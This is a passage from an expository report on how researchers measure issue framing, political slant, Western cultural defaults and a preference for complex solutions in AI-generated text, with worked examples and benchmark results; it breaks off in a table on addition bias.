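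Domain counts can show that a system often cites particular journals or almost never cites a particular trade magazine, and whether two systems differ on the same questions. They cannot show how much of the advice comes from people with practical experience, or whether a system would choose an academic source over an equally useful practitioner one.

An auditor can answer the first question by reading a random sample of cited pages instead of classifying the top domains. The auditor could estimate the practitioner share to within about 5 percentage points by taking one citation at random from each of 400 answers and recording its author and outlet. Taking only one citation per answer keeps systems or answers with many links from dominating the sample. The second question still requires the matched comparison, with the retrieved pages as well as the cited ones.

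## Measuring how generated text frames an issue

Two answers can cite the same sources and get every fact right, yet still lead readers to opposite conclusions. To measure the difference, researchers need to separate a text's stance, the considerations it includes or omits, and its wording and tone.

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks whether to drop the rule that staff must get shift swaps approved a week ahead. Here are two invented answers:

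- Answer A: "Drop the rule. When one firm of thirty people did so, departures fell from nine a year to six. Managers spent four extra hours a week filling gaps, a small price for letting people run their own lives."
- Answer B: "Keep the rule. When one firm of thirty people dropped it, managers had to scramble for four extra hours a week to fill gaps. Departures only dipped from nine a year to six, and customers need to know that someone will turn up."

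Both answers report the same fall in departures and the same extra hours, but they take opposite stances. Answer A covers the staff's control over their time and leaves out the customers, while answer B does the reverse. The wording also differs. Departures "fell" in one answer and "only dipped" in the other.

A stance label alone would miss much of this. If both answers ended with "it depends on the firm", a judge might call both neutral, although one would still favour the staff and the other the customers. Texts with the same stance can also differ in content. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* gives the example of texts in favour of tougher sentencing, which can stress victims, public order or the authority of the state. An auditor can measure selection by listing the relevant considerations in advance and recording which ones each answer mentions. Readers can assess wording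 by comparing sentences that state the same fact.

### Measuring stance with IssueBench

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) measured stance with prompts built from real requests. They started with 1.77 million opening messages to chatbots, kept the English ones about political issues, grouped similar messages and extracted 212 issues. They phrased each issue neutrally ("the legalization of marijuana"), positively (by adding a phrase such as "being a good idea") and negatively ("being a bad idea").

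Annotators then turned real requests for writing help into templates by replacing the issue with a blank. They kept the users' spelling mistakes, so one template asks for a "poeem". This gave 3,916 different templates and

212 issues × 3 framings × 3,916 templates = 2,490,576 prompts.

The tests used a sample of 1,000 templates, which produced 636,000 prompts. An automated judge gave each response one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. A "mostly" label means the text briefly mentions the other side. In a comparison with human labels, the judge sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never confused pro with con.

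Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts get the same label. They tested ten models in late 2024 and mid-2025, and each had a default stance on between 156 and 180 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had 180 default stances, of which 67 were in favour, 69 neutral and 44 against.

A default stance can be acceptable. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote against racism and domestic violence, as almost everyone would want, and it was neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, which Americans disagree about.

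To find out whether the models' stances matched one party's, the researchers compared them on 20 issues with the answers of Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored both voters and models on each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. Across the 20 issues, the models' scores differed from Democratic voters' by 0.27 on average and from Republican voters' by 0.77.

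That is a wide gap, but neither the 20 issues nor the volunteers are a representative sample. The comparison also treats a model's essays like a population of voters. A model that always wrote balanced essays would score 0, placing it close to any party whose voters were evenly divided and far from any party whose voters agreed.

The positive and negative framings test whether users can get the text they ask for. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour of 167 issues and against 197 when asked to, but on many of these it also added unrequested points from the other side. The more often the models wrote purely positive text about an issue by default, the less often they wrote purely negative text about it on request (correlation of −0.58 across issues). A default stance can therefore affect even users who ask for the opposite view.

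### The same method in Swedish

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* applied the method to six newer models and found clearer differences between them. ChatGPT's model mostly wrote neutral text on 77 of the 107 Swedish propositions, while Grok mostly wrote purely supportive text on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposition.

The prompts probably explain part of the models' apparent tendency to agree. IssueBench's neutral prompts name a topic, whereas the Swedish propositions state what should happen. One "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that follows the instruction will argue in favour.

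Propositions that point in opposite political directions can help separate a model's leaning from the effect of the prompt. The study scores each response from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con", leaves out refusals and takes the average. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok gave 11 responses that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con. Its score was

(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

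The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, those five averaged +0.79 and Grok scored +1.92. The five models therefore supported both a new reform and the repeal of an existing one, which suggests that they were largely following the prompt. Grok was more conservative than the others both times, and prompt wording cannot explain that difference because all six models received the same prompts. These scores are provisional because the study appeared before its human check of the automated judge was complete.

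### Why writing requests and questionnaires can disagree

Most earlier studies gave models political questionnaires, such as the Political Compass Test. A questionnaire is easy to run and to compare with surveys of people, but Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers often don't match the stances in its longer texts.

A model given a forced choice can't write the balanced essay it might otherwise produce. On a questionnaire, it must also state its own opinion, which developers may have trained it to withhold. A request for a blog post doesn't require an opinion, so a leaning can appear in the arguments the model selects. A questionnaire also has few items, so the wording of each can greatly affect the result. Using a thousand templates averages out most of that effect. Questionnaires and writing requests differ in a similar way to stated and revealed preferences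 for sources.

IssueBench uses real requests, but it is not fully realistic. It gives every template equal weight, so a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap" counts as much as one for an essay. The annotators also removed phrases that revealed the user's own view, although real users often reveal it. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing contested terms without changing the question reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. A score from neutral prompts may therefore not describe what a user with strong views will read.

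### Comparing a summary with its source

When a model summarises a text, the original can serve as the baseline. Alessa and colleagues, whose paper was published as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measure changes in tone with a framing-change fraction, the share of summaries whose label (positive, neutral or negative) differs from the original's:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(cᵢ ≠ sᵢ).

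Here cᵢ is the label of original i, sᵢ is the label of its summary, and n is the number of pairs. I equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. In this invented example, a model summarises ten reviews:

| Original | Summary | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 3 |
| Positive | Neutral | 2 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 3 |
| Negative | Neutral | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 |

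Three of the ten labels changed, so φ is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the model had turned three positive reviews into negative ones, which would be far worse for the seller. An auditor should report each kind of change separately. In this example, all three changes are towards neutral. One of them softens criticism, which models' citations also tend to do.

In the real data, φ was between 22 and 26 percent for news interviews. For product reviews, it was about 15 percent for three of the four models and 34.5 percent for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. Some of these changes may be labelling errors by the judge. If a judge randomly mislabelled 10 percent of originals and 10 percent of summaries, the labels would differ in about 18 percent of pairs even if every summary kept its original's tone.

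Three labels also capture very little of framing. A summary of a positive heater review can keep the positive label while leaving out a warning that the cable gets hot.

Alessa and colleagues measure selection separately by splitting each original into thirds and using a language model to score how similar the summary is in meaning to each third. They count a summary as biased towards the beginning if it scores more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle. Between 4 and 8 percent of summaries met this condition. This is weak evidence of a fault, because writers may put the main point first and the study has no human summaries for comparison. A list of the original's main points would be a better baseline, since an auditor could check which ones the summary omits.

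### Asking for the same task from opposing sides

With paired prompts, an auditor asks the model to do the same task for two opposing sides. For example, one prompt might request a persuasive memo for dropping a shift-swap rule and another a memo for keeping it. Both memos should be one-sided. The auditor checks whether the model puts equal effort and evidence into both, so each memo is the baseline for the other.

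Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include essays, stories, analysis and jokes. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores three things:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side.
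- Refusals: whether the model declines the task.

For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. However, Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that told it to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

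The low score for Llama also depends on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared the scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave as judges, and their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. Claude marked pairs as failing when one answer said only that the issue was complex or when one side's case was clearly more persuasive, but GPT-5 sometimes passed them. Overall, the two judges agreed on 92 percent of individual pairs, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar test.

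A model could be even-handed, writing equally good essays for both sides on request, and still favour one side whenever the user names only a topic. The even-handedness score also has no direction, so Llama's 66 percent does not show which side received the better answers. Equal effort is a fair standard only where both sides have a reasonable case. If one prompt asks for evidence that doesn't exist, the two answers should differ.

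### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, strongly liberal, mildly conservative and strongly conservative. GPT-5 judges each answer on five kinds of bias, which cover all three parts of framing. Presenting a political opinion as the model's own concerns stance, and covering one side more fully than another concerns selection. Two more concern wording: dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes, and amplifying the user's slant. The fifth is unjustified refusal.

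Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older model o3 had the worst score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Bias was small on neutral and mildly slanted questions and larger on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. The most common forms of bias were personal opinions, uneven coverage and amplification of the user's slant.

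OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations are about other things. If one response in a thousand were political, for instance, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones. The test also leaves out web search, where the choice of sources could add slant.

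### How users rate the same kinds of answers

Political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instead had people judge the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

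*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026) points out that people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as hostile to their side, which biases their ratings. But this tendency would lead Democrats to see neutral answers as leaning Republican, so it can't explain why both parties saw a lean towards Democrats.

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit posts on 20 disputed issues. The ratings covered bias and fairness, among other things, but the main results are for approval. Participants also gave their own position on each issue, so the researchers could calculate an average approval score, from 0 to 1, among participants on each side.

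Their definition of a neutral answer has two parts. First, no other available answer can have more approval from one side without having less from the other. The answers that pass this test form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer y\* is then the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, s₁ and s₂:

y\* = the answer y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

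| Type of answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, both sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but they preferred the two-paragraph answers, so Grok's do not count as neutral under this definition. The two-paragraph format produced the most neutral answer on 12 of the 20 issues. General distrust of AI among conservatives is unlikely to explain GPT's lean, because they would then have given the two-paragraph answers lower scores as well.

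### Where developers and users agree

The next table compares Anthropic's even-handedness scores with the approval gaps that Stray and colleagues found. The approval gap is how much more the liberal side approved of a model's default answers, in hundredths of a point on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Model family | Even-handedness | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% | 7 |
| Grok | 96% | 1 |
| Claude | 94–95% | 6 |
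| GPT | 89% | 12 |
| Llama | 66% | 10 |

Gemini, Grok and Claude ranked ahead of GPT and Llama on both measures. Users in the 2025 study also rated Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted. This agreement is useful because the methods differ so much, but five model families are too few for a firm conclusion, and only Llama was the same version in both columns.

Different measures give different estimates of how large the problem is. OpenAI describes its models as close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, while users saw a clear lean in most models. This is partly because the measures capture different things. An answer can avoid personal opinions and mention both sides but still give stronger arguments for one. A partisan reader may notice this when a judge following a list of faults does not. Llama also does far worse than GPT on even-handedness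 but slightly better on approval, perhaps because the two tests involve different tasks.

Models did worse on charged questions in both kinds of test. OpenAI's models showed more bias, and participants in the study by Stray and colleagues gave the answers lower approval. An audit that uses only calmly worded questions will probably overstate how well a model does in heated conversations.

Outside researchers can check some of these measures more easily than others. Stray and colleagues criticise developers' tests as proprietary and opaque. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which published only examples of its prompts and a shortened version of its judge's instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its dataset and the judge's full instructions.

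### The objection that no neutral frame exists

One could object that all these tests assume a text can be neutral, when nobody can write such a text. Even if each side gets a paragraph, someone has to decide that there are two sides, which arguments represent them and what to call the people involved. One participant in the approval study rejected the two-paragraph format, writing that school vouchers do not have two sides. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the two-paragraph answer than for one that argued their side.

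Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves the user with less information. Trying not to persuade doesn't avoid it either. Stray and colleagues argue that an AI designed never to change anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so.

Stray and colleagues replace neutrality with equal approval, which researchers can measure, but someone must still decide which groups count as sides, and that choice is contestable. Equal approval can also favour the status quo when one side has more power, and people may approve of a false statement. Stray and colleagues expect opponents to penalise misleading arguments but have not tested this. Their study used questions about values, so the definition has less support for factual disputes.

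The objection is valid but limited. No test can certify that a text is free of framing, and a score of zero on any of these scales means only that the text meets that scale's definition. But an auditor can test whether a model treats comparable cases alike without needing a neutral text.

For example, the auditor could write 200 questions about workplace rules and ask each one twice, once as an owner and once as an employee. If 80 percent of the answers to owners mention the effects on staff, but only 30 percent of the answers to employees mention the costs to the firm, the model leaves out the other party's interests far more often when it answers employees. The auditor can establish this without knowing how many answers should mention those interests.

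The auditor still has to argue that the cases are comparable. An owner can change the rule and an employee usually can't, which might justify some of the gap. The auditor could test this explanation by adding questions from employees who have been asked to rewrite the rule. If the gap remains, the difference in authority does not explain it.

Consistency is also a limited standard, because a model can apply the same slanted frame to everyone. If it assumed American employment law in every answer, it would treat owners and employees equally, and the paired test would not detect the slant.

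## Measuring a Western default

A Western default can take several forms. When the owner of the small firm asks about staff turnover without naming a country, the model might recommend a 401(k), give advice that puts independence above respect for the boss, or write as if everyone in the conversation were American. Researchers have tried to detect such defaults with value surveys, choices between culturally different options, and analysis of open-ended text. These methods use different baselines and can give conflicting results for the same model.

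### Placing a model on a map of values

Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten survey questions in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, final version 2024). The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's aims and the qualities children should learn.

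The human answers come from 393,536 survey responses in 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between people. The two main sums form the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, and 107 countries had enough data to be placed on the map.

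To place a model, the researchers told it to answer as "an average human being". They put each answer r on a common scale,

z = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human answers to that question. The weights that place people on the map then turn the model's ten z values into a point. For every model except GPT-3, the researchers averaged the points from ten wordings of the instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The distance from a model to a country is

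d = √(Δx² + Δy²),

where Δx and Δy are the gaps between them along the two axes.

GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. The nearest country was Sweden for GPT-3.5-turbo, the Netherlands for GPT-4-turbo and Australia for GPT-4. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied more on the other axis. The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of these four models, so the map gives little support for calling their values specifically American. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on five open-weight models in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* and concluded that the findings hold for them too.

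A model can be close to a country on the map without representing that country's people well. Telling GPT-4o that it was born and living in Finland increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Telling it the same about Jordan reduced its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36.

The two axes capture only 39 percent of the variation in the human answers, so two models can fall on the same point and still answer many questions differently. The prompts were also all in English, which might suggest a Western respondent. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites evidence that one model's cultural scores shifted markedly with the language of the prompt. But switching languages may not make a model reflect local values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) test the ability to use a language separately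 from the ability to reflect local values, by comparing models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data.

### How much of the position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the same ten questions to 12 models, most of them small. They used ten wordings of the instruction in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), which made 30 prompts. They also repeated one prompt ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

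NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers across the ten repeats, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. For GPT-4o's answers about the country's aims, the ratio is

(0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67 ≈ 2.3.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if its sources are independent. Using √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²) instead leaves about 37 pairs above 1. However, the ratios for the commercial models may be too low because the researchers could not fully measure these models' random variation, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a σ_seed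 of zero on every question.

Despite its name, σ_culture measures how much the models differ from each other and contains no information about human cultures. The ratio therefore shows whether an auditor could tell the models apart from a single round of questions, but not whether they share a Western lean.

Suppose the average answer across countries is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 12 models average between 8.7 and 9.3. If the standard deviation between models is 0.2 and each model's combined noise is 0.3, the ratio of noise to standard deviation is 1.5 for every model. All of them fail the test, although they are all about four points above the human average. The ratio rises as the models become more alike, so a strong shared default could make every model fail.

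The positions on the map are better evidence about a shared lean. Ten of the 12 models could be placed, and all ten fell in the self-expressive half with the neutral tone. The friendly and combative tones moved them further in that direction on average, so the neutral wording alone does not explain the lean.

Individual positions are much less certain. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study (2.42), but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. An auditor can therefore say with some confidence that these models lean towards self-expression, but should be wary of saying that a particular model resembles Finland. Being in the self-expressive half of the map is also weaker evidence of a Western default than being close to a Western country, because that half includes countries such as Uruguay.

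A model can have a low ratio even when its answers are unstable. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its ratio was still only 0.57 because the models disagreed widely on that question.

The survey method also fails when a model refuses to answer. Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, declined the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. These questions are among those that best separate cultures, so leaving out models that refuse them could bias a comparison.

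### Stability, extrapolation and steering

An auditor should compare the noise in a model's answers with the differences between human populations to see whether the noise could hide cultural differences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using 180 survey questions and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

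The models' preferences were also unstable in a task that did not ask about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in culturally opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the rewritten letters. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

A study that uses one survey format has a serious problem if changing the format shifts a model's answers by more than the differences between countries. Such a shift doesn't rule out a shared lean, which may be larger than the shift or appear in every format. An auditor can check by running the survey in several formats and reporting the result for each.

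Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell also tested extrapolation, the assumption that a model's alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts its alignment on others. They grouped 65 countries using all six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups using fewer. With only a few dimensions, the result was close to chance for both the human data and the models' answers. A model's answers about God and petitions are therefore weak evidence about what it will assume when someone asks about pensions.

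Their last test was of steering, or prompting a model to answer as people in a particular country would. With one published prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even with the optimised prompt, a country's answers were usually closer to another country's than to the model's imitation of them.

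Tao and colleagues were more positive, because naming a country moved GPT-4o closer to 71 percent of the countries on the map. Both findings can be right, since a model can move closer to a country on two axes while its answers to 180 questions remain unlike those of any population.

### Choosing between culturally different options

A choice test has a model apply its values to a problem, whereas a survey has it state them. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas about work, family, education and other subjects. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, each written to reflect the values of one of the ten groups of societies in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The answers did not name the cultures, and the researchers balanced the order of the answers. A model with no preference would choose each group's answer 10 percent of the time.

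| Group of societies | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo (English-speaking) | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, and it was also the most common choice in each of the seven subject areas. Position bias can't explain this, because its effect was negligible.

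The Nordic, Germanic and Anglo answers together received 43.9 percent of choices, compared with an expected 30 percent, but the Nordic answers account for almost three-quarters of the excess. The Anglo answers did only slightly better than chance and no better than the sub-Saharan African ones. The Nordic result fits the map, where GPT-4o was closest to Finland and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden. An auditor should report the groups separately, because a combined "Western" score would hide the difference between Nordic and American values.

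The result depends on how well the answers represent the cultures. OpenAI's o3 wrote them from descriptions of each group's values, and reviewers checked that they were reasonable and distinct. Rahman and Salam do not compare the models' choices with those of people from the ten groups. If people in Nairobi and Cairo also preferred the "Nordic" answers, a model's preference for them would not show a Western default. Those answers might appeal to many people because they favour consensus, or o3 might have written them more persuasively than the others.

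A forced choice can exaggerate a leaning here, as it can in the tests of source preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries. The model favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when it could. *CCD-Bench* does not offer a neutral option.

A developer's home country does not reliably predict these preferences. In *CCD-Bench*, models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but models from the same country often did not. The Chinese Qwen models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested also fell in the self-expressive half of the map. However, *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot. An auditor should test each model instead of inferring its default from its developer's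 country.

### Comparing open-ended text with and without a country

Analysing open-ended text avoids both survey questions and fixed options. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ...". They used five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and six versions of the prompt. Five versions named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and the default version named no country. Twenty outputs for each combination gave

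5 concepts × 6 versions × 20 outputs = 600 metaphors.

The researchers then used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Averaging the 20 lists for a concept and version gives a centroid, which represents their typical meaning. For each concept, the researchers measured the distance from the default centroid to each country's centroid, using

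distance = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two centroids. A smaller distance means more similar metaphors.

If the default is closer to the American centroid than to the Indian one, for example, the unspecified prompt may lean American. Comparing the United States with four other countries on five concepts gives 20 such tests. Each cell below names the country that was significantly closer to the default, and a dash means no significant difference.

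| Concept | US or Japan | US or China | US or India | US or Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | – | – | US | US |
| Death | – | US | US | US |
| Success | Japan | – | – | – |
| Family | – | – | – | – |
| Freedom | – | – | US | Brazil |

The default was closer to the United States in six comparisons, further away in two and not significantly different in 12, which is weak evidence of a general American default. With 20 tests at the 5 percent level, about one would be significant by chance, and the researchers mention no correction for this. Under a strict correction, which divides 5 percent by 20, both results against the United States and the one for freedom and India would no longer be significant. The four strongest results would remain significant, but they concern only time and death.

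Even these four may reflect the other countries' prompts more than the default. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors about death described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. This repetition could put the Indian and Chinese centroids far from any general metaphor about death. The default would then be closer to the American centroid even if its metaphors were not distinctively American.

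Adding more countries would help test this explanation. If the default were equally close to Finland, Australia and the United States, the lean might be Western rather than specifically American. If it were also close to Kenya and Peru, the model might be writing general metaphors. Readers from several countries could also judge whether the default metaphors seem to come from a particular place.

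In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) instead measure how many cultural perspectives a model includes. They collect free-text answers to 175 questions, sort the content by perspective and calculate how evenly it is spread. The normalised score is 0 percent if all the content reflects one perspective and 100 percent if every perspective has an equal share. The baseline was only 13 percent, which indicates that a few perspectives dominated. But the score doesn't identify which ones, since an entirely Confucian answer would score as low as an entirely American one.

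### Insider and outsider positioning

Text can also reveal a default by whether its narrator writes as a member of the community (an insider) or describes it from a distance (an outsider). In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked five models to write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in ten countries. An automated judge labelled each reporter an insider or an outsider.

The reporter was an outsider in 5 to 21 percent of scripts set in the United States and 19 to 94 percent of those set elsewhere, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the figure was 6.5 percent for the United States and averaged 58 percent across the other nine countries. This difference is large, but it comes from a single task. The comparison also included no western European country, so it can't distinguish a Western default from an American one. The prompts named the country, so they tested how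 a model writes about a known place, not what it assumes when no place is given.

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, applied the idea to answers to real questions. Their framework, FRANZ, labels insider and outsider positioning along with features such as empathy and generalisations about groups. They collected 376,350 posts from Reddit communities about seven countries and generated answers with three small models. All three mostly wrote as outsiders, though Ministral wrote as an insider more often than Llama or Gemma.

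The researchers compare models within each country but warn against comparing countries directly, because people in different communities ask different questions. A question about local slang may be more likely than one about phones to get an answer in an insider's voice. The prompts also included the name of the Reddit community, which usually revealed the country. To study what models do when no country is named, an auditor would need to remove the community's name and any other clues in the post.

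The insider label was also less reliable than the outsider one. When two people checked samples of the judge's labels, one agreed with 75 percent of the insider labels and the other with all of them. They agreed with 99 and 96 percent of the outsider labels, respectively. The judge may also respond to wording such as "we" and "I understand", which can make an answer sound friendly without making it local.

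Whether an answer speaks as an insider or an outsider is separate from the content of its advice. An answer could say "here in Portugal, we top up our 401(k)s" while recommending an American pension plan. Another could describe Portuguese employment law accurately from an outsider's position. The second answer gives better advice, and a machine that claims to live in Portugal may mislead its user.

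### Counting the assumptions directly

None of these instruments counts how often a model assumes an American workplace. An auditor could do this by collecting answers to management questions that name no country and recording every country-specific law, institution or currency.

Suppose that 120 of 200 answers contain American details, 10 contain details from another country and 70 contain neither. If 45 percent of the people who ask such questions are American, and nothing in the prompt reveals where they live, about

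0.60 × 0.55 = 33 percent

of answers would give American details to someone outside the United States. This matters more to users than the model's position on a map. The auditor should also record whether each answer states its assumption, because "if you are in the United States, consider a 401(k)" is much less likely to mislead the owner in Portugal.

Asking the same questions in Portuguese would show how much the model's default to American details depends on language. Naming Portugal in the English questions would show whether the model can correct that default when given the location. If American details still appear, the model is also ignoring or misapplying information the user provided.

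## Measuring a preference for complex solutions

Even a model that knows the firm is in Portugal may propose several new schemes when dropping the shift-swap rule would be enough. A reader who calls this answer "too complex" could mean any of four things:

- The answer is long.
- The language is hard, for example because it uses technical terms.
- The solution has many parts for the owner to set up.
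- The solution costs a lot of time or money to keep going.

The length of a response doesn't always match the complexity of the solution it recommends. A model could take 600 words to say "drop the rule", while "buy scheduling software" is three words long and may commit the firm to years of fees.

A solution is too complex only if a simpler one meets the same need. If people are also leaving over pay, dropping the rule won't be enough, and a longer plan may be justified. A measurement therefore needs a simpler alternative and evidence that the alternative works. Researchers often leave out this comparison. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) cites a survey of 229 papers on language models in software engineering, only 5 percent of which compared their results with a simpler approach.

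### Addition bias in people

Addition bias is a tendency to solve a problem by adding elements when removing some would work as well or better. Psychologists first described it in people. In one task from *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021), participants had to stabilise a Lego platform that rested on a single corner brick. They could add bricks to support it, or remove the corner brick so that the platform sat flat on the layer below.

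Across eight experiments, people were less likely to find a useful removal when nothing prompted them to consider one, when they had only one chance to notice the flaw in adding, or when they had more to keep in mind. This suggests that people often overlook removal rather than consider and reject it.

Ganguly and Menzies report that a replication by Fillon and colleagues counted 1,155 additive changes and 297 subtractive ones, about four to one. A smaller replication had mixed results. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, gave 55 Swedish and American adults a Lego task and a task of making tile grids symmetrical. On neutral grid patterns, the adults added and removed about equally often. In the Lego task, a bias appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those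 who only added. Swedish adults used removal more than Americans did. The sample is too small to rule out a general bias, but the results suggest that a single puzzle is a poor way to measure one.

### Addition bias in language models

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave similar puzzles to models that are now well out of date. In one, the model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, so "abba" and "bb" were both correct. In another, it had to make a five-brick and a four-brick Lego tower the same height. In a third, it had to say how it would change a sandwich recipe that included a banana. In the last, it edited its own summary of a text to improve it. The table shows how often each model added something, even if it also removed something.

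| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome from "abb" | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% (405B) |
| Lego towers | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% (70B) |
| Sandwich with banana | 63.5% | 0.1% | 0% (70B) |
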